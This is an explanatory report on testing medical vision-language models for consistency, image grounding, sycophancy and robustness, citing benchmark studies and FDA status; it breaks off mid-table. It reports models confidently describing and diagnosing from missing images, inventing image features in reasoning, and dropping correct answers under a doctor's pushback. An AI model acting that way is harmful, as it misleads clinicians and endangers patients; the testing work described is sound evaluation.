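# Testing the behavioural reliability of medical vision-language models for regulators and buyers

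## What these models do, and what regulators and buyers need to know

A medical vision-language model (VLM) takes a medical image and some text as input and produces text as output. For example, it can answer the question "Is the heart enlarged?" about a chest X-ray, or it can follow an instruction to write up the findings and draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate. Earlier medical AI software highlights a spot for the radiologist to review and describe, while the newer models process the whole image and draft many of the findings (Palmer, 2026, STAT News).

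Developers mostly judge these models by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right against an answer key, or by how closely a draft report matches a radiologist's own. A hospital would also want to know whether the model gives the same answer about the same X-ray when the question is worded differently, whether the answer depends on the X-ray at all, and whether the model keeps a correct answer when a doctor disagrees. These are questions of *behavioural reliability*, the extent to which a model's answers depend on the clinical evidence and stay the same despite irrelevant changes in wording, format, image quality or social pressure.

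### How a medical VLM works

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main designs. The most important design for question answering and report drafting has three parts. An image encoder, a neural network for pictures, turns the X-ray into lists of numbers representing its visual features. An adapter converts those numbers into "visual tokens", a format that a language model can process alongside words. The language model, a network trained to continue text, then receives the visual tokens and the prompt, the text accompanying the image. It produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it.

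This design does not guarantee that the answer depends on the image. The model is trained on huge numbers of medical images paired with reports. MIMIC-CXR, a widely used dataset, contains about 377,000 chest X-rays with their reports. From such pairs, a model learns what pneumonia looks like, but also which sentences are common in reports, so it can often produce a plausible sentence from the prompt alone. Many systems also choose each token with some randomness, so the same X-ray and question can produce different answers.

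The prompt can be long. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, Harrison.ai's drafting software analyses the current image together with earlier images, the patient's clinical history and earlier reports. A radiologist would consult the same material, but if last month's report mentions fluid around the lung, a model can report fluid again whether or not the new image shows any.

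Some developers build their products on a *foundation model*, a large general model often made by another company. Some foundation models do not generate text, such as the "dual encoders" that Mehmood and colleagues describe. These learn to match images with text, and developers can reuse them as the starting point for software that only detects or classifies.

Medical VLMs have roughly three uses: answering questions about an image, drafting a report, and assisting the clinician who reads the images, for instance by sorting urgent studies to the top of the list or offering a second opinion on a doubtful shadow. For question answering, researchers rely on a few public question sets. VQA-RAD consists of radiology images with questions that clinicians wrote and answered. SLAKE pairs radiology images with questions in English and Chinese, and also marks organs and lesions on the images. PathVQA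 covers pathology, the study of diseased tissue, with questions generated largely automatically from picture captions. Many of the questions in these sets have yes-or-no answers, so a model can get a fair number right by guessing.

Draft reports are harder to score. Mehmood and colleagues checked how 13 representative studies had evaluated their models. Four used BLEU or ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a draft shares with a reference text, and four used human experts. None used RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings and the relations between them. Several of the 13 models do not write reports, which lowers these counts, and the reviewers do not present them as figures for the whole field. Still, a draft can score well on shared words while contradicting the reference, because "there is a pneumothorax" and "there is no pneumothorax" have most of their words in common.

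### One X-ray and the terms for testing it

Suppose a chest X-ray from an emergency department shows a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on the left. A doctor asks the model whether there is a pneumothorax, and it answers that there is a small one on the left. This answer earns full marks on a question set.

*Consistency* means giving the same answer when the doctor repeats the question or rewords it, for example by asking "Is there air in the pleural space?" instead of "Is there a pneumothorax?" Testers measure inconsistency by the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the answer changes after a specified change to the input. If a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 200 patients in two wordings, and 30 answers change, the flip rate is 15 per cent. If 15 of those answers go from right to wrong (*corrupting flips*) and 15 from wrong to right (*corrective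 flips*), accuracy is the same for both wordings, even though 30 patients got a different answer. A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model is good either, because a model that answers "no" to every question about pneumothorax has a flip rate of zero but misses every case.

*Robustness* means that a model stays accurate when the image or its origin changes. The model should still find the pneumothorax when the image comes from a portable bedside machine, when the exposure is poor, or when the patient belongs to a group that was rare in the training data. Mehmood and colleagues consider robustness poorly tested. Many influential evaluations use chest X-rays from a single institution and include few children or patients from poorer countries.

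*Grounding* is the dependence of the answer on what the image shows, as opposed to the accompanying text. If the prompt mentions a tall young man with sudden chest pain, a model might answer "pneumothorax" from that description, because the condition is typical of such patients. One way to find out is to put another patient's normal X-ray in place of the original and ask again. (Computer scientists also use "grounding" for linking a phrase to a region of the picture. A model can draw a box around part of a lung without its answer having come from there.)

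Now the doctor replies, "I don't see a pneumothorax. Are you sure?" If the model withdraws its correct answer, that is *sycophancy*, which means abandoning or changing an answer to agree with the user when the evidence does not support the user. The *resistance rate* is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps under such pressure. A good assistant should still reconsider when it receives new evidence, for example if the doctor adds that a CT scan an hour later showed no air.

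*Calibration* is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer with 90 per cent confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient. In an upright patient, the air in a small pneumothorax tends to collect at the top of the lung. If the X-ray cuts off that area, the right response is that the image cannot rule out a small pneumothorax.

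A model can do well on some of these properties and badly on others. Which ones matter most depends on the product and the decision someone has to make about it.

### Two decisions

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses whether the product is safe and effective for its *intended use*, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, for whom and in what setting. The same model could underlie one product that "helps radiologists find pneumothorax on chest X-rays of adults" and another that "drafts the chest X-ray report", and the two need different tests. Rewording users' questions is a central test for a product that holds a conversation, but FDA would learn little from it when the manufacturer fixes the prompt and the user types nothing.

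Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing to a device already legally on sale. It does not have to compare the product with the rivals on a hospital's shortlist. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through de novo classification, and high-risk devices need full premarket approval with clinical evidence.

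The buyer, typically a hospital or radiology practice, needs to know whether this version works at its own site and whether it is better than the alternatives, including buying nothing. FDA clearance doesn't establish either, because the site's scanners, patients and writing habits may differ from those in the manufacturer's data. The software may also differ from the version FDA reviewed. FDA can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission.

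Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools closely before relying on them. She holds vendors responsible for supplying products that keep working well, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening". Her remarks concern large teaching institutions. A small hospital may have nobody to do this work and would gain the most from cheap tests.

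### Where products stand in December 2026

FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, by MedTech Dive's count, and radiology is among the leading fields. Generative products that write radiology reports are at an earlier stage. In March 2026, FDA gave its Breakthrough Device designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, which its owner, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes as a generative vision-language model. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) says it is reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive the designation. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts report text from chest X-rays, received it in June, according to *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai announced a designation in November. *FDA expedites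 Modella AI PathChat DX development* (Scientist Live) reports that PathChat DX, a pathology product with a language model that also takes images, has the designation too.

FDA's Breakthrough designation gives a company priority in its dealings with the agency, but not permission to market its device. An article on Mondaq describes the programme as a way to speed the development and review of devices that might diagnose or treat serious conditions more effectively. According to Harrison.ai's release, its drafting software is for investigational use only, and 16 per cent of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

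The same release reports a pilot study in which radiologists who were shown a draft finished 49 per cent faster, and an internal validation in which the drafts contained on average 63 per cent of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Both are early figures from the company itself, and neither measures how often a wrong draft leads a radiologist into a mistake, which is the harm that sycophancy and poor grounding would cause. Harrison.ai has also released the newest of its underlying models for research use, so hospitals can encounter such a model well before the FDA rules on the product.

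Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) reported in September that FDA had granted 510(k) clearance to chest X-ray software from the company DeepHealth. The software is derived from a foundation model. It detects and localises abnormalities such as lung nodules and pneumothorax, and Hall does not describe it as writing reports. The ICE Community reports an earlier clearance for an Aidoc tool that flags rib fractures and also runs on a foundation model. Products like these have a fixed set of outputs, which a tester can compare with known answers. Their clearance is not evidence that FDA has accepted free text from a VLM.

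The term "report drafting" can mislead in a similar way. In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced European certification of a2z-Drafter, which detects 182 findings on CT scans. It outputs a structured list, which the hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text. The company does not call the product generative, and the FDA has not cleared it. Buyers need to ask what writes the sentences in the draft report.

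Sources disagree on whether FDA has authorised a generative device in any field of medicine. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that FDA did not appear to have done so. In September, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that it had not. But in June UpDoc announced that FDA had cleared what the company described as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). A consultancy article, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), linked the announcement to clearance number K253281.

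FDA's records resolve only part of this. Its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies K253281 as a drug-dose calculator and dates the decision to 23 December 2025. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, who can report their readings by voice or text to a "Conversation Service". The software calculates insulin instructions from settings that a healthcare provider has chosen, and later modifications must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The summary does not use the terms "generative" or "language model". Innolitics is also less certain than its title suggests. It concedes that UpDoc may have been announcing a newer clearance that is not yet public, and that FDA's public record identifies no foundation model.

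A difference in definition might explain the conflict, though this is a guess. In an earlier executive summary, FDA reserved the term "GenAI-enabled device" for devices to which generative methods are integral. If a language model in UpDoc only gathers the patient's readings while fixed rules set the dose, officials may not count UpDoc as one. FDA's public list of AI devices is little help, because the agency compiles it mainly from AI-related terms in published summaries and does not claim that it is complete. The word "generative" can also cover more than language models. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (2025), a review of 1,016 authorisations, found over 100 devices that use AI to generate data, none of which uses a large language model.

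So the conflict remains, but UpDoc does not interpret images, and the position is clearer for tools that do. According to the September statement, none of the generative report-drafting tools had FDA authorisation, and Harrison.ai's November release confirms this for its own. There is also no settled standard yet for these tools to meet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is a discussion paper, not guidance.

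## Tests that repeat, reword or reorder the question

A tester can measure consistency without an answer key, by asking a model the same question about the same image in several ways and counting how often the answer changes. The difficult part is making sure that nothing else changes, and that the new wordings really ask the same thing. For yes-or-no questions, a sound version of the test has six steps:

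1. Fix the image, the model version, the settings and any text that accompanies the question. Start a new session for every run, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
2. Write several paraphrases of each question. Ask clinicians who haven't seen the model's answers whether the two wordings could ever have different right answers for the same patient. If they could, drop the paraphrase.
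3. Ask the original question several times without changing a word.
4. Ask each paraphrase the same number of times.
5. Sort every answer into "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
6. Count the changes. Where an answer key exists, count corrupting and corrective flips separately.

### Two ways to count flips

When each question has several paraphrases, "flip rate" can mean two things:

- Per-paraphrase flip rate = paraphrases whose answer differs from the answer to the original question ÷ all paraphrases
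- Any-paraphrase flip rate = questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the answer ÷ all questions

A test that rewords each question several times can report either how often a single rewording changes the answer or the share of cases in which at least one rewording does. The second figure can be much higher. If each paraphrase has a chance *p* of changing the answer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change among *k* paraphrases is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With an 8 per cent chance and five paraphrases, that is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34 per cent. A vendor could report 8 per cent and a critic 34 per cent from the same test, and both would be right. The lower figure is the chance that a doctor who rewords a question once gets a different answer.

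In practice, flips are not independent. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a large test of reworded chest X-ray questions, reports a per-paraphrase flip rate of 4.8 per cent for MedGemma-4B, a small medical VLM from Google. If flips were independent, 13.7 per cent of questions with three paraphrases and 21.8 per cent of those with five would have at least one flip. The actual figures were 12.4 and 18.2 per cent, which suggests that flips cluster in certain questions. The any-paraphrase rate still rises with the number of paraphrases, so it means little unless the tester also reports that number.

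### Why identical repeats come first

A model might answer the same question differently when asked twice, so an answer that changes after a rewording may not have changed because of the wording. Most models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs.

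Models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. The company sent one text prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. When it changed the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 responses were identical. Some models don't offer the temperature-zero setting. According to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8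 rejected it when accessed through Amazon's cloud service.

Those 80 responses all began with the same 102 tokens, so a bare "yes" or "no" probably varies less than a long text. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which leaves more room for variation. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) reports repeated runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43 video clips. Depending on the configuration, 16 to 37 per cent of the clips received different labels across runs.

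Random variation also differs greatly between models. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, gave five general-purpose models 50 X-rays of fractured wrists and ran the same prompt five times through the ordinary web interfaces. ERNIE 5.0 detected 30 per cent of the fractures in one run and 74 per cent in another, while Gemini 3.1 Pro detected at least 98 per cent every time. On dental X-rays, *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones* found that ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition for 62.5 per cent of images, and Gemini for 37.5 per cent. Another dental study, *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts*, found strong agreement between two rounds for all three models it tested. A tester therefore can't rely on another study's figure for random variation.

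Unless evaluators also repeat the same prompt, they can mistake variation that would occur anyway for sensitivity to wording. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts. When two operators gave Grok's fast mode the same prompt on the same charts, its readings agreed only 50 per cent of the time. With two differently worded prompts, they agreed on 42 per cent of charts, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording.

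To subtract the random part properly, the tester has to repeat the paraphrases as well as the original. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the original question with probability *p* and to a paraphrase with probability *q*. One run of each gives different answers with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the original differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the paraphrase with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two same-wording probabilities from the mixed-wording probability leaves (p − q)², which is zero only when the wording doesn't change the probability of a "yes".

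For example, let *p* be 0.9 and *q* be 0.6. Answers to the two wordings then disagree 42 per cent of the time. When the same wording is repeated, the answers disagree 18 per cent of the time for the original and 48 per cent for the paraphrase. The average is 33 per cent, so the change in wording adds 9 percentage points. A tester who repeated only the original would subtract 18 instead of 33 and attribute 24 points to the wording.

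An any-paraphrase rate should be compared with a baseline from the same number of identical repeats. If an identical repeat changes the answer 3 per cent of the time, five repeats will produce at least one change in about 14 per cent of cases (again assuming independence). The 34 per cent in the earlier example should therefore be compared with 14 per cent, not 3 per cent.

Some studies of text-only models already measure the effects of exact repeats and changed inputs separately. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses 30 identical repeats of each question for one score and five wordings for another. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 24 per cent of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct under exact repeats at temperature zero, and 57 per cent when the inputs varied.

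### PSF-Med: rewording questions about chest X-rays

PSF-Med contains 26,850 questions about 9,785 chest X-rays from three collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, PadChest from Valencia in Spain, and VinDr-CXR from Hanoi. About four in five questions ask whether a finding is present. For each question, Sadanandan and Behzadan had GPT-4 write five or six paraphrases, for example by replacing a term with a synonym or rearranging the sentence. They then instructed another language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare each paraphrase with the original and keep it only if both wordings would have the same yes-or-no answer for every possible chest X-ray. This left 92,856 paraphrases, about 3.5 per question.

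They tested medical and general-purpose models, using temperature zero for those they ran themselves and "deterministic settings" for the others. Software sorted the answers by keywords such as "present" and "absent", and discarded between 3 and 9 per cent of responses, depending on the model, because it couldn't classify them. The discarded responses included hedged answers such as "cannot determine", so a change from "yes" to "cannot determine" did not count as a flip, although a doctor would notice it.

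Flip rates ranged from 3 to 37 per cent. The lowest rates on MIMIC-CXR, 3.3 and 4.2 per cent, came from two versions of MedGemma-4B with additional training of the kind described in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026). The table gives the rates for five models without this training.

| Model | Per-paraphrase flip rate, MIMIC-CXR | Any-paraphrase flip rate, MIMIC-CXR |
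|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | 35.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 55.1% |

The columns are inconsistent. A model that flips on about 11 per cent of paraphrases should flip at least once on roughly 11 per cent of questions or more, but the second figure is lower than the first for two of the MedGemma models. The columns probably come from different versions of the question set. The paper's appendix breaks down results for 4,998 MIMIC-CXR questions, while the final set contains only 3,266. The paper also defines its flip rate as the any-paraphrase rate but labels its main results as per-paraphrase rates.

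MedGemma-27B is less stable than the smaller MedGemma-4B in one column and more stable in the other, so anyone choosing between them would get a different answer on stability depending on the column. RadFM is the least stable in both columns, so its ranking is more certain.

General-purpose models also change their answers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had flip rates of 19 and 23 per cent on MIMIC-CXR, but they were tested only on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips across models, so these rates aren't comparable with the others. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) also found that general-purpose VLMs often change their answers after harmless rewording, or after the image shifts by a few pixels.

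Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report how often answers change when the identical question is repeated. Random variation may be small for short answers at temperature zero, but without measuring it, nobody can say how much of a 6.7 per cent flip rate it accounts for.

### Do the paraphrases mean the same thing?

In one of the paper's examples, MedGemma-4B answered "yes" to "Does this X-ray show a pneumothorax?" and "no" to "Is there radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung?" Many people use the two terms interchangeably, but with a small pneumothorax, like the one in the emergency patient described earlier, the lung is still almost fully expanded. A careful reader of the X-ray could reasonably answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

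Another PSF-Med example pairs "Does this show atelectasis?" with "Is there evidence of lung collapse?" The model answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Atelectasis is a loss of air from part of the lung, ranging from a thin band to a whole lobe, and radiologists tend to say "collapse" when the loss is severe. PSF-Med also uses "collapsed lung" for pneumothorax, which is a different condition. If the model took "lung collapse" to mean pneumothorax, it was answering two different questions.

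A similar doubt applies to the paraphrases that caused the most flips, which may have changed the question's meaning. Changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" had flip rates of 25 to 35 per cent, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for synonyms. "Any sign of" arguably requires less evidence, since a faint shadow may be a sign of pneumonia without being enough to diagnose it.

The check on the paraphrases was not strict enough to rule out faulty pairs as a cause of flips. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a sample of 500 pairs, it disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 42, or 8.4 per cent. That disagreement rate is higher than MedGemma-4B's per-paraphrase flip rate, so faulty pairs could explain a good part of the flips in the more stable models. They can hardly explain why RadFM flipped more than five times as often as MedGemma-4B on the same benchmark. According to the paper, formal human review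 would strengthen the results. For a regulator's purposes, the reviewers should be clinicians.

### A feature that responds to formal wording

Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked for a cause inside MedGemma-4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal numbers into thousands of "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of input. For 158 clear flips, they compared the features for the original question with those for the paraphrase at the 17th of the model's 34 layers. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most.

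The feature responds to formal clinical language. Its activation was 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" but at most 50 for "Can you see X?" Individual words don't seem to explain the difference, because "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" gave 342 and "Any evidence of X here?" only 68, though both contain "evidence". When the feature was active, the model was more likely to answer "no".

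To test whether the feature helps to cause the flips, the researchers removed only that feature's change from the model's internal state for the paraphrase. On average this undid 45 per cent of the shift between "yes" and "no", and in 23 of the 158 cases it reversed the flip. The same operation had almost no effect on 158 cases without a flip. Setting the feature to zero for every MIMIC-CXR question reduced the flip rate from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent and accuracy from 78.2 to 76.9 per cent.

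A simpler remedy worked almost as well. Rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before it reached the model reduced the flip rate to 12.4 per cent. A manufacturer can do this without access to the model's internals.

The feature explains only part of the problem, in one model. One of the paper's five example flips, the atelectasis pair, clearly goes against the pattern, because the model answered "no" to the casual wording and "yes" to the formal one.

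### Reordering brain scans and answer labels

Reordering avoids most of the arguments about whether two wordings mean the same thing. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested models on MRI scans from 90 patients with brain tumours. Half had a glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body. The two can look very similar on a scan, but pathologists had confirmed every diagnosis from tissue. Each model received the scan as a series of images, or slices, and had to answer "GBM", "MET" or "UNSURE".

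The researchers first recorded each model's answer with the slices in their natural order. They then changed one thing at a time, for example by reversing the slices, shuffling them, naming the two diagnoses in the opposite order in the prompt, or rewording the prompt. They counted any change from the model's first answer as a flip, including a change to "UNSURE". They tested T1 MRI with contrast dye, which highlights the active tumour, separately from T2 MRI, which highlights swelling. Each cell in the table lists the T1 figure first and the T2 figure second.

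| Model | Slices reversed | Diagnoses named in opposite order | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 5.6% / 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 5.6% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 19.3% / 27.8% |

MedGemma-27B, the only model of the four with specialised medical training, was by far the least stable. Naming metastasis before glioblastoma changed its answer for most patients, although the scans were the same. Its flip rates for reworded prompts were also well above its rates for reworded chest X-ray questions in PSF-Med, so a flip rate measured on one task does not reliably predict the rate on another.

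Of the changes to the slices, reversing their order gives the clearest evidence, because a radiologist can scroll through a scan in either direction and should reach the same diagnosis. Shuffling the slices breaks up the anatomy, which would also make the scan harder for a person to read. The result also depends on the shuffle used. On T2 scans, Qwen3-VL had flip rates of 27.8, 21.1 and 17.8 per cent under three different shuffles.

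The models also had to list the slices that showed the tumour, and those lists matched the experts' markings about equally well whatever the order. So a model could change its diagnosis while listing much the same slices. A user who checks only whether the model found the right slices would miss the problem.

On T2 scans, reversing the slices changed 13 of GPT-5.4's answers. Of these, 10 became right and 3 became wrong, which would raise its accuracy from 52 to about 60 per cent. The model was getting nearly half the cases wrong to begin with, so many of its changes probably landed on the right answer by chance, and the paper offers a similar explanation. Someone comparing only the accuracy scores might instead conclude that reversing the slices improves the model.

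Khoramfar and colleagues set the temperature to zero but, like Sadanandan and Behzadan, report no repeat runs with identical inputs. Random variation could explain much of a flip rate of 3 or 6 per cent, particularly with only 90 patients. It is much less likely to explain rates of 59 or 68 per cent, especially as rewording the prompt changed far fewer of the same model's answers.

### What a flip proves

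If a model answers "yes" and "no" to equivalent questions about the same X-ray, one of the answers is wrong. The rate of these contradictions therefore limits the model's accuracy. If two wordings get opposite answers in 15 per cent of cases, the model's average accuracy over the two can't exceed 92.5 per cent, because only half of its answers in those cases are right. A contradiction is still a fault when the image is ambiguous, because the model should have answered that it couldn't tell. A hospital can run this test on its own recent X-rays before anyone has established the correct diagnoses, because the tester doesn't need to know which answer is wrong.

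A stable answer can still be wrong. Güler and colleagues also asked whether each wrist fracture extended into the joint, which affects the decision to operate. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the five models on this question, with agreement between runs that is conventionally called "substantial". But it was right only 52 per cent of the time, and giving the more common answer for every patient would have scored 62 per cent. A model can also be stable because it makes little use of the image. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found that the medical VLMs with the lowest flip rates were also the most likely to give the same answer with the X-ray removed.

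## Tests that remove, swap or degrade the image

A tester can find out whether a model uses the X-ray by keeping the question fixed and changing the image. If the tester removes the emergency patient's X-ray, or replaces it with one from a patient without a pneumothorax, the evidence for the original answer is gone, so the model should change its answer or decline to answer. If the tester only adds a little noise to the original X-ray, a radiologist can still see the air, so the model should give the same answer until there is enough noise to hide the finding.

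A flip rate, the share of answers that change when the image is altered, can't be interpreted unless the tester reports what the alteration was. A rate of 5 per cent would be good if the tester added faint noise, but alarming if the tester swapped each X-ray for one showing the opposite finding, because the answers should then change.

| Change to the image | Right response |
|---|---|
| No image at all | Point out that the image is missing |
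| Another patient's image, finding also present | Same answer |
| Another patient's image, finding absent | Opposite answer |
| Slight noise, blur or rotation | Same answer |
| Damage that hides the finding | Say that the image can't settle the question |

Some evaluators combine these tests with others, for example by putting social pressure on the model while showing it a blank image, or by sorting models on both consistency and image use.

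### Accuracy without the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research put six models through six stress tests in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They collected scores on six medical benchmarks but removed the images from only two. These two are sets of multiple-choice questions, one drawing on the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and the other on *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Each question comes with a short case history and at least one image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of the skin. The table gives accuracy with and without images for five models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, scored below 40 per cent either way.

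| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | 175 NEJM questions that need the image, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% / 67.6% | 86.6% / 82.9% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 65.0% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% / 67.0% | 84.8% / 82.7% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% / 66.5% | 80.5% / 78.4% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% / 37.3% | 69.9% / 68.9% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

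GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on JAMA without the images, but that alone isn't evidence of a fault, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study judged the JAMA questions mostly solvable from the text. A doctor who reads about a productive cough and a fever would also suspect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray, and an answer based on the history can be sound medicine. When testers remove the image from questions like these, they learn more about the questions than about the model.

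The last column therefore matters most. It covers 175 questions that clinicians agreed need the image, and whose text may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among five options would score 20 per cent. Without the image, four of the models scored between 34 and 38 per cent, which the patient history can hardly explain.

Two further tests suggest that GPT-5 relies on the answer options when it has no image. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, its score without images fell from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent, though that is a difference of ten answers out of 175 and may be partly chance. They then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5 scored 20 per cent without images, which is the chance rate for five options, so it couldn't pick out the right answer without the original wrong ones. The complete questions may have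 been in its training data, since many are public, or a set of plausible wrong options may give away the right one. With the images included, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9 per cent, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

The researchers also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which is the right choice when the image is missing. A model that used this option properly would have scored close to zero, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored higher than they had without it. GPT-4o scored close to zero on the 175 questions even without an "Unknown" option, because it mostly refused to answer. A ranking by accuracy would put it last, so a tester needs to count refusals separately from wrong answers.

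In the sixth test, the researchers asked the models for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions and audited the explanations by hand. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Some explanations supported a correct answer with features that weren't in the image, and in one published example the model had received no image. The audit doesn't establish how common these failures are.

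Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often models describe images that don't exist. They asked questions about images in 20 fields without attaching the images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Prompts with instructions typical of benchmark tests raised this to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five types of missing medical image, 200 times each. It diagnosed disease more often than it reported a normal result, and its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload fails, a doctor could receive a confident diagnosis of cancer instead of an error message.

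Asadi and colleagues also divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Across four models and six benchmarks the result averaged 70 to 80 per cent. This sounds damning, but the ratio includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70 per cent with images and tosses a coin without them gets 50 ÷ 70, or 71 per cent. It is fairer to subtract chance from both scores:

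- Share of accuracy left without the image = (accuracy without image − chance) ÷ (accuracy with image − chance)

For GPT-5 on the 175 NEJM questions, this gives (37.7 − 20) ÷ (66.3 − 20), or 38 per cent, while the plain ratio gives 57 per cent.

Researchers trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the images. On questions it hadn't seen in training, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Many of the answers must therefore be predictable from the text of the questions, so a high score on such a benchmark is very weak evidence that a model can read X-rays.

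How a tester removes the image also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the prompt unchanged. Testers who tell a model that the image is missing will therefore underestimate how much it can answer without one.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Removing the image shows what a model does without one, which may differ from what it does with one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Without an image, Google's Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present, which is a perfect result on a removal test. Given a photograph of a cat instead, it usually replied that it couldn't answer "because there is no chest". But when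 the researchers substituted an X-ray from a patient with the opposite finding, Gemma gave the same answer as it had for the original X-ray nearly half the time.

The researchers made two swaps for each question that a system had answered correctly. One replacement came from a patient with the same status for the finding, so the answer should stay the same. The other came from a patient with the opposite status, so the answer should change. Testers need both, because an erratic model changes many answers whatever the new image shows. The useful figure is the difference:

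- Swap difference = share of answers changed after the opposite-status swap − share changed after the same-status swap

A perfect reader would score 100 points. A model scores zero if it gives the same answer to every image or changes its answers at random.

| System | Changed, same status | Changed, opposite status | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
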